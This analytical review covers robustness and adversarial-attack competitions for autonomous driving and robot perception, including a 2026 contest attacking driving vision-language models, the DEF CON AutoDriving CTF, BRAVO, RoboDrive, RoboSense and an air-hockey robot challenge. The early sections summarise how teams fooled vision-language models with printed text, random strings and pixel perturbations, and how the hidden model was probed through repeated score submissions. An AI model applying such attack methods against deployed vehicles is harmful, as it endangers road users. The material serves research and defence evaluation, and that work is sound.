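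Teams also had some indirect access to Dolphins, because each could submit twice a day for 20 days and every score included the hidden model's answers. Teams could keep whatever raised the score without knowing why it worked, and WZBC_AbeLiuXL chose its components by comparing official scores. Phase II was therefore partly a transfer attack and partly a black-box attack with a few dozen queries. To measure transfer alone, the organisers could run each team's final Phase I method, unchanged, against a model that had never contributed to a public score, and publish the result for each model.

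### Visible text and altered pixels

Two of the five leading teams used typographic attacks, which rely on visible text. Vision-language models learn to read, and they may treat words in an image as evidence about the scene even when the rest of the image contradicts them.

In team_hymeng's version, a language model read each scene's questions and answers and wrote short phrases about objects, risks and driving behaviour. The team then printed the phrases on all six images, in text boxes that covered about 8% of the picture on average. These mixed phrases scored 60.63, compared with 53.38 for phrases about behaviour and risk alone and 44.62 for phrases that only named objects. When the team instead added cues to the questions as text, it scored 37.84, barely more than making no changes. The penalty for added characters accounts for some of that difference, so the result doesn't prove that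 the models ignored the added text.

MR-CAS, the winner, blurred the parts of the images that seemed most relevant to the questions and covered all six views with meaningless strings of letters, digits and symbols. It chose the strings using a genetic search against a substitute model. In the team's tests, the average correctness grade was 74.5 with blurring alone, 64.7 with the strings alone and 54.4 with both. These grades measure agreement with the substitute model's earlier answers, so they are not comparable with the official grades.

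MR-CAS found that random strings did more damage than meaningful words, with grades of 58.3 and 64.4 respectively. This is hard to reconcile with team_hymeng's finding that the choice of phrase changed the score by up to 16 points. The two teams tested different words on different models, and team_hymeng reports no test with meaningless strings. It remains unclear whether the models responded to the meaning of the text or would respond to any prominent lettering.

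The other three teams used gradient-based attacks, which made small changes to pixels across the images. They differed mainly in what they tried to disrupt:

- team_tong pushed the model towards particular wrong answers and also appended very short texts, such as "None.", to most types of question. The texts contributed little. Removing all of them cost less than one point in a local test. For questions about motion, the added text and the altered images pushed the model towards different wrong answers, and the attack improved when the team dropped the text.
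- WZBC_AbeLiuXL concentrated on questions whose answers influence later ones, and gave extra weight to safety questions that were hard to disrupt. Its official score rose from 50.23 to 71.19 as it added components. The largest single gain, 8.34 points, came when it began to select questions this way and to attack their answers directly.
- JNU_AdvML ignored the final answers and disrupted the internal representations that pass from the model's vision part to its language part. The team expected different models to have more in common there than in their answers. It scored 69.26.

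Success seems to have depended on changing the whole scene. When team_tong confined its changes to the areas around objects, its local score fell by 15 to 18 points. When team_hymeng reduced the amount of text on the side cameras, its official score fell to 41.17, about 4 points above the score with no attack. A real sign or sticker would usually appear in one or two cameras and fill a small part of the picture, so these attacks would probably be much weaker on a road.

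### From a wrong answer to a wrong turn

The score also barely reflects how dangerous the wrong answers would be. All questions in a scene count equally, so a mistake about a parked car counts as much as a missed pedestrian. The grader is a language model, and contestants adapted to it. It rated very short wrong answers as only moderately wrong, so team_tong aimed for longer ones. Such changes may make the grader rate an answer as more wrong without making the answer more dangerous.

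Both target models date from 2024. The contest had no defence track, so nobody had to show whether filtering text in images or checking that the six cameras agree would have stopped the leading attacks. Zhang and colleagues recommend both measures and propose a defence track for future contests. They also suggest using video or a closed-loop test, because this contest used single moments and the models' answers did not control a vehicle.

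The attack in the earlier study by three of the organisers reduced DriveLM's ChatGPT grade from 66.60 to 43.73. In the study's closed-loop test, where the model's output affects the driving, the attack caused more collisions and lowered the car's infraction score by 23.88% (the score falls as the car commits more violations). But the outcome depends on the rest of the driving software.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on three complete driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, an annual competition for cars in the CARLA simulator. They designed patches that an attacker could print and place on a road, and added them to the simulated streets. They assumed the attacker could read the model that processes the camera images, but not the rest of the program.

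Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs, and none of the cars finished its route. Patches designed to steer the car off course all failed at first, even though they fooled the models. Two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, use a model to predict a series of points for the car to drive through, and other software converts these points into steering commands. On a straight road, a patch made TCP's model aim left, towards the opposite lane, but the car did not follow because TCP steers towards the next GPS target when the predicted points are too far from it.

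When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rules, the patches used against it pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without its rules, probably because of the controller that turns predicted points into steering. The GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. A contest that scored only the model's predictions would have counted these failed attacks as successes.

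The GPS rule corrects the car's direction but does not prevent unnecessary braking, which can also cause an accident in traffic. Wong and colleagues did not design their patches to evade the rules, and an adaptive attack might do so by keeping each deviation too small to trigger them. The study covers only two locations in one simulated town. The three programs it tested date from 2021 and 2022 and use neither lidar (laser scanners that measure distance) nor any other second view of the road. Daylight washed out the patches' colours, so the researchers turned off the simulator's lighting effects on them, which made the attacks easier.

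### The AutoDriving CTF

Hackers had been competing to make simulated cars crash for several years before the CVPR contest. In September 2020, the Chinese technology company Baidu held a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), where teams earn points by solving security problems, on self-driving cars. Murray (2020) calls it the first of its kind and reports that 24 teams competed for 24 hours. ASGuard, a team from the University of California, Irvine, won in the final hour. One task was to write a program that could win a car race, and another was to design a patch for a truck that blocked the road.

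The contest moved to DEF CON in August 2021 as the AutoDriving CTF, and several members of ASGuard helped to organise it. The Dark Tangent, in *AutoDriving CTF at DEF CON 29*, a forum post that sets out the organisers' plans, describes these tasks among others:

- **Road graffiti.** Players design an image for an area of the road surface, and succeed if the car drives out of its lane. The image has to mislead the car in the same direction for many frames, because otherwise the car only zigzags.
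- **The white truck.** A truck blocks the car's path, and players design an image for the truck that hides it from the car's object detector. The task imitates real accidents in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise obstacles such as a white truck.
- **False GPS signals.** Players feed the car false positions, within a set distance of the true one, until it leaves its lane. At the hardest level, the car also uses lidar and motion sensors to work out where it is.
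- **"CrashMe".** Players control other vehicles and try to provoke the car into a crash. Their own vehicles may not drive into it.
- **Forensics.** Players examine lidar recordings from before an accident and identify the frames that an attacker altered.

The organisers ran each attack through the car's driving software, so fooling a detector counted only if the car then did the wrong thing. This was harder than what the 2026 contest required, which was any wrong answer about a single moment. In the lane task, the graffiti had to cause the same mistake repeatedly as the car approached and the view changed.

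More than 100 teams took part in 2021 and 93 had valid scores, according to the forum user number6 in *Auto Driving CTF*. The University at Buffalo (2021) announced that its team came fifth, the highest place of any team from the United States. The organisers published videos of some attacks but do not seem to have published how many teams solved each task or how many attempts they needed. The 93 scores are therefore a poor measure of how easily the cars crashed, particularly as teams could also earn points for forensics or for finding ordinary software bugs.

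The organisers also meant some of the targets to be weak, since one of their stated aims was to build a set of vulnerable driving components for security research and evaluating defences. A solved task shows that an attack can work against such a component, but a better-designed car might resist it. The format seems to have worked well for training. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on attacks against self-driving cars, reports that all five winning teams found the contest's simulation platform helpful. Two of them asked for an online version because the platform needed powerful graphics processors. This requirement may have put teams with less equipment at a disadvantage.

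Later editions made the cars harder to fool. In 2022 the organisers added a task in which players had to alter a stop sign so that the car would drive past it. The car tracked objects from frame to frame, so hiding the sign for a few frames no longer worked. For 2024, DEF CON's *AutoDriving CTF* lists traffic situations taken from real driving records, such as jaywalkers and double-parked vehicles. It also lists tasks in which players write route-planning programs for situations that human drivers find difficult.

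The organisers also wanted to attack real vehicles. They planned to put a car on a rack with a screen in front of its windscreen camera, and use its steering commands to calculate where it would have gone. The pandemic kept the 2021 contest almost entirely in simulators. They announced the plan again for 2022, but no results from it appear to be public.

### Physical attacks and dangerous traffic

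Two contests at computer vision conferences called for attacks that someone could carry out on a real road. SafeBench, hosted by a CVPR workshop in 2023, had separate attack and defence tracks for both perception and planning. In the perception attack track, teams designed surface patterns for objects such as stop signs and pedestrians to confuse an object detector. In the planning attack track, they designed traffic situations that would make a car crash or fail to finish its route. According to SafeBench's *Challenge Tracks*, the planning score combined the collision rate with measures such as how far the car strayed from its route.

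SafeBench tested perception and planning separately. The perception tracks measured only how accurately the detector found objects, so a team could win without showing that its pattern would cause an accident. The planning defence track assumed that the car had accurate data on the positions of all surrounding vehicles and the state of every traffic light, so the winning car could be one that would fail at the first perception error. The organisers do not seem to have published the results.

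The organisers of ROAM (2024), a contest at another computer vision conference, ECCV, asked each team for four printable patches. Two had to make detectors miss cars or pedestrians, and the other two had to make them detect cars or pedestrians that weren't there. The organisers inserted the patches digitally into driving images and tested them on five detectors whose designs they kept secret. Using five detectors makes an attack less likely to win by exploiting one model's peculiarities, which was a risk in the 2026 contest because it used a single hidden model. The organisers also planned to print the top three teams' patches and test them under real light and with different cameras. This would have directly tested how much less effective digital attacks are in the physical world, but there is no sign of published results from it either.

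In other contests, entrants look for dangerous situations without altering what the car's sensors detect. In the *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, a software-testing contest, six programs competed by automatically searching for situations in which two simulated driving programs would fail. The organisers scored the entrants on how well they found failures and how varied those failures were, so an entrant could not do well by repeating one crash with small variations. In the *Adversarial Driving Scene Generation Challenge*, the teams' task is to create artificial driving scenes that expose weaknesses in systems that learn the whole driving task.

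None of these contests ranks complete driving programs by how well they withstand attacks on their cameras. Wong and colleagues propose a leaderboard in CARLA that would do so, with some teams submitting attacks and others driving programs. Contestants could then try to defeat the GPS rules and controllers as well as the model, which would show whether the protection seen in TCP and NEAT still works when attackers know about it.

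## Fixed sets of degraded sensor data for driving and robot perception

Most robustness contests for driving and robot perception have no attacker. Teams train on ordinary data, such as clear street scenes. The organisers then test every model on the same harder inputs, which may involve bad weather, unfamiliar objects, a faulty sensor or a different kind of robot. Recent examples are BRAVO, which followed a similar contest in 2023, and RoboDrive, whose organisers expanded it into RoboSense.

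### Bad weather and attackers

A poor score in such a contest is useful evidence. If a model misses pedestrians in still images of moderate fog, nobody should rely on it to drive in fog. A good score is weaker evidence, because the test covers only the conditions the organisers thought of. Converting it into a crash rate also requires knowing how often each condition occurs and how the rest of the car reacts. Records of road incidents in poor visibility are a better source for that.

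Good scores are even weaker evidence that a model can withstand attacks. A very simple model might add up a million pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. If every value may change by one unit, random noise typically moves the total by about 1,000 units, the square root of a million, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the signs can make every change move the total in the same direction, for a shift of 1,000,000 units. Real networks are more complicated, but they have the same weakness. A model can perform well under heavy noise and still fail under much smaller deliberate changes, such as those used in attacks on driving models.

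### The 2023 forerunner

BRAVO's forerunner took place in 2023 at UNCV, a workshop on uncertainty in computer vision. *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) reports 73 registered teams and 19 public entries. Its 19 rows of results include the organisers' baseline and an entry with identical scores.

The images came from MUAD, a computer-generated set of street scenes. Rain, snow, fog and unknown objects appeared only in the test images. Teams had to give each pixel a label and a confidence value, and the organisers ranked them by how well low confidence picked out unknown objects. The winner scored 95.16% and the runner-up 95.15%. The runner-up was better at labelling pixels, with 51.2% to the winner's 48.9%, but this did not count towards the ranking.

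Both teams added artificial bad weather to their training images. The winner did so because the supplied training data had no bad weather, and the runner-up chose its effects after studying the test images, which contestants could download without the labels. Their results are therefore better evidence of how models handle conditions their developers expect than of how they handle conditions their developers did not expect.

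### How BRAVO measures reliability

BRAVO's organisers work at valeo.ai, a research laboratory of the car-parts company Valeo. Vu and colleagues divide reliability into two parts. Semantic reliability means that a model labels known things correctly in poor conditions and that its confidence matches its accuracy. Out-of-distribution reliability means that it can detect kinds of objects absent from its training.

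Confidence matters because a car could slow down or alert the driver when its perception model has low confidence in a prediction, but a wrong prediction with high confidence would not trigger either response.

The table describes the nine measures and lists the 2024 winner's averages. The first six measures cover pixels that show known things, and the last three compare these pixels with those that show unknown objects.

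| Measure | Meaning | 2024 winner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean intersection over union (mIoU) | For each class, correctly labelled pixels as a share of all pixels that either the model or the true labels assign to the class, averaged over classes | 76.7% |
| Calibration error | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 2.0% |
| AUROC | Chance that a correctly labelled pixel has higher confidence than a wrongly labelled one | 91.4% |
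| False positive rate at 95% | Share of wrong pixels accepted, if the confidence threshold accepts 95% of correct ones | 38.8% |
| AUPR-Success | How well high confidence picks out correct pixels | 99.4% |
| AUPR-Error | How well low confidence picks out wrong pixels | 40.0% |
| AUROC, unknown objects | Chance that a pixel of an unknown object has lower confidence than a known one | 97.7% |
| AUPRC, unknown objects | How well low confidence picks out unknown objects | 81.7% |
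| False positive rate at 95%, unknown objects | Share of known pixels flagged, if the threshold flags 95% of unknown ones | 12.9% |

Even for the winner, a threshold low enough to accept 95% of correct pixels would also accept more than a third of the wrong ones.

The organisers first subtract the calibration error and the false positive rates from 100%, so that higher is always better. They then combine the first six measures into a semantic score S and the last three into an out-of-distribution score O, using the harmonic mean both times. The final score, the BRAVO index, is the harmonic mean of the two:

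BRAVO = 2SO / (S + O)

The winner had S = 69.8 and O = 88.1, for a BRAVO index of 77.9. The index is a harmonic mean, so it falls further below the ordinary average as the gap between the two scores grows. The entry PhyFea, which trains a model to respect physical constraints, had S = 66.3 but O = 22.5. Its index was 33.6, compared with an ordinary average of 44.4, and was below all three of the organisers' baselines in its track.

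This severity is reasonable, because an accurate model can still give useless confidence values. One baseline labelled pixels about as accurately as the smallest of the winning team's DINOv2 models (67.2% mIoU against 66.5%). But its AUROC for known things was only 47.0%, slightly worse than chance, while the DINOv2 model's was 91.8%. The baseline's confidence came from a method for finding unknown objects, which may explain why it was so poor at finding ordinary mistakes.

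### Why a simple decoder won

The 2024 contest received nearly 100 submissions, though Vu and colleagues describe methods from only five groups. Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman of Eindhoven University of Technology won the track that allowed only one labelled data set, Cityscapes. They describe their method in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024).

The team started with DINOv2, a vision model already trained on a huge, varied collection of unlabeled images. It divides an image into small square patches and converts each into a list of numbers. The team added a linear decoder, a single layer that turns each list into a score for each of the 19 Cityscapes classes, and trained the whole model on Cityscapes. The class with the highest score becomes the label, and its estimated probability becomes the confidence. The team used no special method for detecting unknown objects.

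To find out what mattered, they changed one part at a time:

| Model | BRAVO index | Semantic | Unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large, 8-pixel patches, linear decoder (winner) | 77.9 | 69.8 | 88.1 |
| DINOv2, large, 16-pixel patches, linear decoder | 77.2 | 70.8 | 84.8 |
| DINOv2, giant, linear decoder | 76.1 | 70.0 | 83.4 |
| DINOv2, giant, Mask2Former decoder | 64.5 | 49.7 | 92.1 |
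| DINOv2, small, linear decoder | 69.9 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| DeiT III, small, linear decoder | 54.1 | 62.8 | 47.6 |

The last two rows show the value of pretraining. DeiT III has the same architecture and size as the small DINOv2 model, but it was trained on ImageNet-1K, a much narrower collection of photographs. The index was almost 16 points lower with DeiT III, mostly because it was worse at recognising that an object was unknown.

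More surprisingly, the linear decoder beat Mask2Former, a far more complex one. Mask2Former labelled pixels slightly more accurately, with 78.2% mIoU to 77.6%, and was better at finding unknown objects, so a contest that scored only one of these would have favoured it. It lost because its confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes on known things. At the 95% threshold it accepted 63.6% of wrong pixels, compared with 37.6% for the linear decoder. Kerssies and colleagues used Mask2Former's confidence values unadjusted, so calculating them better might have changed the result.

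Weather also contributed little to the winner's lead. On real images of fog, rain, snow and night, the winner scored 67.3 and the best entry from another team scored 66.6. On real images of unusual objects, the scores were 89.9 and 70.7. That other entry beat the winner on artificial raindrops and lens flare. For driving in snow, the two models are much closer than the overall ranking suggests.

The organisers put Kerssies and colleagues' lead over the second-placed team at 16.7 points because they list a weaker entry from that team. Kerssies and colleagues compare themselves with the team's best-scoring variant and report a lead of 10.1 points.

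DINOv2's pretraining data probably included fog, snow and many of the "unknown" objects. The contest limited the labelled driving data to one set of city scenes but did not limit the pretraining data. This hardly matters to a car maker, since a real car can use the same pretrained model, but it makes the test less informative about how a model handles something absent from all its training data.

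Vu and colleagues were also surprised that results were worse in the track that allowed several driving data sets, where the best score was 62.6. This is only weak evidence that extra driving data doesn't help, because the Eindhoven team did not enter that track. A Czech Technical University method with the same design in both tracks had a slightly higher index with more data, 60.8 compared with 59.4.

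### BRAVO 2025 and synthetic training data

UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) announced a second edition with both original tracks and a new one in which teams could train only on synthetic images. The server opened on 1 May 2025. The organisers planned a session at CVPR in June and a second deadline before ICCV, another computer vision conference, later in the year. They do not seem to have published any results.

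In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) trained segmentation models on labelled synthetic scenes and unlabelled real ones. When they added labels for one-sixteenth of Cityscapes, their model reached 85% mIoU, matching a model trained on all the labels. Synthetic scenes can evidently replace a lot of human labelling, though this result does not show how such models cope with fog or snow.

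*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that ordinary image classifiers trained on generated images coped much worse with corruptions than those trained on real photographs. Artificial snow reduced a standard network's accuracy from 80.1% to 44.3% when it was trained on real photographs, and from 42.9% to 7.1% when it was trained on generated images. This is probably because real photographs include some blur, noise and bad weather, while the generated ones were too clean. Driving simulators can produce rain and fog deliberately, so the entries in BRAVO's synthetic track may not have had this weakness.

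### RoboDrive 2024

RoboDrive tested a wider range of driving tasks. It drew 140 registered teams from 93 institutions and nearly 1,000 submissions (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *The RoboDrive Challenge*). In four of the five tracks, teams used only camera data to locate surrounding vehicles and people, map the road layout, work out which parts of the surrounding space were occupied, or estimate distances. The fifth track combined cameras with lidar and tested performance when sensors partly failed, for example when some of the lidar's beams stopped working.

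The camera tracks used 18 corruptions of images from nuScenes, a public driving data set. They included fog, snow, darkness, compression damage, and several kinds of blur and noise. The rules on the RoboDrive Challenge website allowed no driving data other than nuScenes for training and banned training on the test corruptions or any of their component operations. The organisers checked each team's code. This makes RoboDrive a better test of unexpected conditions than the 2023 contest, in which teams could simulate the test weather, although RoboDrive teams still knew the list of corruptions in advance.

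The table gives the final-phase scores. Half of the nuScenes detection score (NDS) is based on how well a model finds objects, and half on its errors in estimating their position, size, direction, speed and other attributes. Scores in the distance track measure error, so lower is better.

| Track | Measure | Baseline | Winner | Baseline in fog | Winner in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | NDS | 22.8 | 52.1 | 21.4 | 36.7 |
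| Road mapping | mIoU | 15.7 | 48.8 | 19.2 | 28.6 |
| Occupied space | mIoU | 8.7 | 22.3 | 7.8 | 16.8 |
| Distance | Relative error | 30.4 | 18.7 | 46.4 | 34.3 |
| Detection with failing sensors | NDS | 39.1 | 49.7 | – | – |

These results don't include scores on clean data, so it is hard to tell how robust the winners are. A detector that scores 52 under corruption has lost little if it scores 60 on clear images, but about a third of its performance if it scores 80. The winning detector more than doubled the baseline's score, but this may be partly because it is better in all conditions. Kong and colleagues call the gain a 56% relative improvement, apparently because they divided by the winner's score, but it is 129% when measured against the baseline.

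Fog was the worst of the 18 conditions for the winners in object detection and distance estimation, and the third worst for the winners in road mapping and predicting occupied space. The object detection winner gained 50.6 points under one kind of random noise but only 15.3 in fog. If the scenes were about equally hard for each corruption, the contest led to more progress on electronic noise than on fog, which is common and dangerous for drivers.

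The overall score gives all 18 corruptions equal weight, so image compression counts as much as fog. DeepVision beat Ponyville by 1.9 points overall, and more than half of that lead came from zoom blur, where it scored 37.1 to Ponyville's 18.8. Kong and colleagues attribute zoom blur to rapid changes in focal length. Car cameras usually have a fixed focal length, though driving forwards at speed can cause a similar effect. On brightness, darkness, fog, frost and snow alone, DeepVision's lead shrinks to about half a point, and Ponyville was slightly better in fog.

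In the track on occupied space, the winner, ViewFormer, scored more than twice as much as the runner-up, which had 10.3. The third-placed team scored 8.9, barely better than the baseline. One of ViewFormer's techniques was to play the video backwards, so that the model could use later frames to interpret earlier ones. A moving car has no access to future frames, so ViewFormer's score overstates what the model could do on the road.

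### RoboSense 2025

The successor contest extended the idea to drones and walking robots. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest drew 143 teams from 85 institutions in 16 countries. All the tests used recorded data or simulation rather than physical robots.

| Track | What was new in the test | Measure | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with language | Degraded camera images | Average score for answers | 43.7 | 60.4 |
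| Social navigation | Hidden test runs among moving people | Combined score | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| Sensor placement | Lidar mounted in unfamiliar positions | Mean average precision | 60.5 | 78.4 |
| Drone navigation | 190 unfamiliar categories of aerial scene | Average of two retrieval rates | 37.3 | 49.8 |
| Change of platform | Lidar data from a four-legged robot instead of a car | Mean average precision | 35.0 or 47.1 | 58.5 |

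As with RoboDrive, the results don't include each model's performance without the change, so the table shows improvement over a baseline but not what share of the lost performance the winners recovered.

In the language track, models answered questions about what was in a scene, what would happen next and what the car should do. The winner, TQL, improved most on open questions about objects and scenes, where the baseline had scored around 20. However, it got 53.1% of the multiple-choice perception questions right, compared with the baseline's 78.6%. This drop is hard to see in the average score because question types with more questions count for more. TQL also got every question about the image corruptions right, after training that included such questions.

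Unlike in the other tracks, a simulated robot's movements in the navigation track changed what it saw next. The score gave 40% of the weight to reaching the goal, 30% to taking a short route and 30% to staying at least half a metre from people. It did not count collisions separately, though a run with a collision probably counted as a failure to reach the goal, because the success and collision rates never add up to more than 100%. The winner collided with someone in 32.4% of its runs, compared with 39.2% for the baseline. The team with the fewest collisions, 30.8%, finished outside the top five. A hospital or shopping centre would probably want a scoring rule that prioritises avoiding collisions.

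Sensor placement matters to car makers because the same detector may have to run on vehicles with different roof shapes. The winner improved mean average precision, which measures how well a model finds objects without raising false alarms, by 17.9 percentage points. Kong and colleagues call this an 18% relative improvement, but it is about 30% relative to the baseline. The winner was much worse than the runner-up at estimating objects' speeds, with an average error of 2.57 metres per second against 0.58. The runner-up had the better NDS, which takes speed into account, but the rules used NDS only to separate near-ties.

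In the drone track, a model received a written description and had to find the matching aerial image. The winner's first choice was correct 38.3% of the time, compared with 25.4% for the baseline. The correct image was among the winner's first ten choices 61.3% of the time, and among the runner-up's first ten 66.1% of the time. The runner-up's model would suit a system in which a person checks the suggestions, but a drone acting alone would depend on the first choice.

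The platform track gave teams labelled lidar data from cars and unlabelled data from the new robots. The first phase tested the models on data from drones, and the second on data from a four-legged robot, which scans from much lower down. Under the rules, the final ranking combines both phases, but the published scores come from the second. The winner's gain is uncertain because Kong and colleagues give conflicting figures for the baseline. Their description implies an average of 35.0 for cars and pedestrians, but the class scores in the results table average 47.1, and the overall score there is 45.1. Depending on which class scores are correct, the winner improved on the baseline by about 23 points or about 11. If the higher baseline is correct, three of the seven leading teams scored below it.

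### What the winners had in common

Large pretrained models did well in all three contests. DINOv2 was the basis of the winning entry in BRAVO's main track and the winning distance model in RoboDrive. The top two RoboSense language entries used general vision-language models with 8 billion and 72 billion parameters. The Eindhoven team's experiment is the best evidence that pretraining itself helps, because it compared models of the same size and design. Bigger models were not always better, though, since the giant version of DINOv2 did slightly worse than the large one.

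The most widespread strategy, according to RoboDrive's organisers, was augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Its effect is hard to judge because losing teams used it too. DeepVision altered the frequencies that make up each image, and applied the same changes to successive video frames so that the model could still learn from motion. SafeDriveSSR, which won the road-mapping track, randomly shuffled some of the pixels during training. It scored 58.5 under one kind of noise, compared with the baseline's 5.2, but beat the baseline by only 9.4 points in fog. Shuffled pixels look more like noise than like fog, so augmentation may have helped most where it resembled the test conditions.

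The third common approach was to combine several models in an ensemble. The 2023 winner let three models vote on each label, and TQL used voting in RoboSense. In McGill University's BRAVO entry, one model labelled known things well but was very poor at noticing unknown ones, and it had an index of 36.0 on its own. An ensemble of that model and two models of a different design reached 61.1.

McGill's ensemble also shows why BRAVO needs several measures of confidence. It was better than the winner at giving misclassified pixels lower confidence than correct ones, but its confidence values differed from its accuracy by an average of 52.7 percentage points. A car that slowed down whenever confidence fell below a fixed level, such as 80%, would need these values corrected first.

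Ensembles also take more computing time, because the car has to run every model on every frame. Neither BRAVO nor RoboDrive included computing speed in its score, so a method could win even if it was too slow for a moving vehicle.

### Do synthetic corruptions predict real bad weather?

Real bad weather is expensive to photograph and label, so contests often add it to clear images with software. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this shortcut most directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They tested many segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, first on real scenes of fog, rain, snow and night, and then on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial corruptions at medium strength. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the real scores rise with the artificial ones along a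 straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute overall, although not for every condition. This seems too generous for a safety test. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with one score accounts for about 58% of the variation in the other for the overall average, 75% for snow and only 12% for fog. The night result is less surprising, because the usual brightness corruption makes images lighter. But artificial fog is meant to imitate real fog, and it predicted performance in real fog much less well than artificial frost did.

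BRAVO offers a second check because it includes both real and artificial conditions. Vu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between scores in real rain and scores with artificial raindrops on the lens. The correlation was higher, at 0.94, between scores in real rain and scores on clear images in which the organisers had replaced the surroundings with random backgrounds. Since random backgrounds look nothing like rain, the scores probably correlate because some models are better than others at everything, which makes scores on almost any two difficult tests correlate. Many of the entries were also variants of the same few methods, so they are not independent evidence.

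Models' scores on real images of unusual objects had almost no correlation with their scores in real fog, rain or snow (between −0.04 and 0.03). A developer who tests a model only in bad weather therefore learns almost nothing about how it will react to an animal or a piece of furniture on the road. Scores on artificial objects pasted into street scenes were a better predictor of scores on real unusual objects, with a correlation of 0.69.

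A high correlation means that models tend to rank similarly in both kinds of test, but they may still score lower in one. BRAVO's winner scored 73.9 with artificial raindrops and 72.7 with artificial lens flare, but 67.3 in real bad weather and darkness, its lowest result on any of the six parts of the test. The rival closest to it in the real conditions had a larger gap, scoring 76.4 with artificial raindrops and 66.6 in the real conditions.

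Artificial corruptions can therefore help find weak models early with little effort, and the evidence for snow is fairly good. RoboDrive's fog results should be treated with more caution, because artificial images of fog have proved a poor guide to real ones. Fog was also among the hardest conditions for the winning teams. Testing their models on real foggy scenes would show whether their modest gains carry over.

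## Competitions on real robots

Physical trials add problems that recordings and simulators, like those in RoboSense, leave out or can only imitate. When a mallet strikes a puck, the puck's motion changes abruptly, and a small error in the angle can turn a goal into a miss. Measurements and commands take time to travel between the robot and the computer. Joints and grippers wear, so the robot changes slightly over a week of trials. The organisers also have to stop the robot from injuring people or damaging itself, which can mean overriding the program they are testing.

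Physical trials are also slow, so competitions run few of them. The 2023 Robot Air Hockey Challenge ran each program 1,000 times on each of three simulated tasks. On a real table, 1,000 attempts at one task would take 2.8 hours without pauses. With fewer trials, measured success rates are less precise. A 2024 contest on real robots had 24 handovers. For a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points after 24 attempts, compared with 1.6 after 1,000.

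### The air hockey task

According to the organisers' slides for the Robot Air Hockey Challenge, 47 teams registered, 11 qualified and seven played in the tournament. Each team wrote a program to control a seven-jointed industrial arm holding a mallet. Fifty times a second, the program receives the positions and speeds of the puck and the joints, and returns target positions and speeds for the joints. Motion-capture cameras track the puck on the real table, so the programs don't have to interpret images. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out one of the most important problems in robotics.

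The qualifying stage had three tasks. In "Hit", the arm had to score against an opponent that moved in a fixed pattern. In "Defend", it had to stop an incoming puck and keep it, and in "Prepare", it had to move the puck from the edge of the table to a good shooting position.

Teams developed their programs in an idealised simulator, but the organisers scored them in an altered one. There, the arm responded slightly differently, the measurements contained noise, airflow pushed the puck off course, and the tracking system sometimes lost the puck. To imitate the scarcity of real-world data, the organisers let teams try their programs in the altered simulator and download the data only once a day.

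The organisers later tested each change separately. The table shows average success as a share of each team's success in the idealised simulator.

| Change | Hit | Defend | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds differently | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.9% |
| Noisy measurements | 97.0% | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| Airflow disturbs the puck | 91.8% | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| Tracking loses the puck | 91.4% | 81.8% | 92.0% |
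| All four | 75.2% | 70.5% | 79.0% |
| All four, worst-affected team | 53.5% | 40.4% | 52.6% |

The first change mattered little because the arm's controller corrects its own errors as it moves, and most teams filtered out the noise. Liu and colleagues say hitting is the most sensitive task, although the averages on the slides show a larger loss in defending. Both simulators are somewhat idealised, so the loss on hardware could be greater than any of these figures.

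### Penalties for unsafe movement

A program received three penalty points for any ten-second episode in which the mallet left the playing area or moved more than 2 cm above or below its proper height. Exceeding a joint's range added two points, exceeding its speed limit added one, and slow computation added between half a point and two. A program with up to 500 points in 1,000 episodes counted as "deployable", one with up to 1,500 as "improvable", and the rest as "non-deployable". The organisers ranked every deployable program above every improvable one, regardless of how well they played.

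The limit was lenient, since a program could move the mallet out of bounds in 166 of 1,000 episodes and still count as deployable, but it changed the ranking. The team RL3_polimi had the third-best success score but finished seventh of the 11 qualifiers, behind a program that never scored a goal or broke a rule. RL3_polimi had 920 penalty points for hitting and only 1.5 for defending, where it used ATACOM, a method that restricts the program to movements within the arm's safety limits. The organisers' own ATACOM baseline had at most 33 penalty points on any task, though it was much less successful than the best teams.

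In the tournament, programs played each other in simulated 15-minute games. The limits were 45 penalty points for "deployable" and 135 for "improvable". In the results, a program above 135 lost to any opponent that stayed below it. Air-HocKIT outscored AJoy 57–2 in one game but lost because it had 238.5 penalty points. AJoy won five games this way, despite being outscored in each.

| Team | Method | Qualifying score | Tournament points | Goals for and against |
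|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Mostly planning, with some learned parts | 73.8 | 33 | 270–8 |
| SpaceR | One learned program for the whole game | 34.4 | 21 | 31–97 |
| Air-HocKIT | Five learned skills, with hand-written rules for switching | 66.2 | 20 | 232–40 |
| RL3_polimi | Learned skills and tuned rules, with hand-written switching | 41.0 | 11 | 25–99 |

SpaceR finished second largely because of other teams' penalties. It lost both of its games against Air-HocKIT, 24–8 and 23–4. Air-HocKIT had a fault in the part of its program that switches between skills, and averaged 271 penalty points a game in the first round. After the team fixed the fault, the average fell to 12, and the program lost only to AiRLIHockey.

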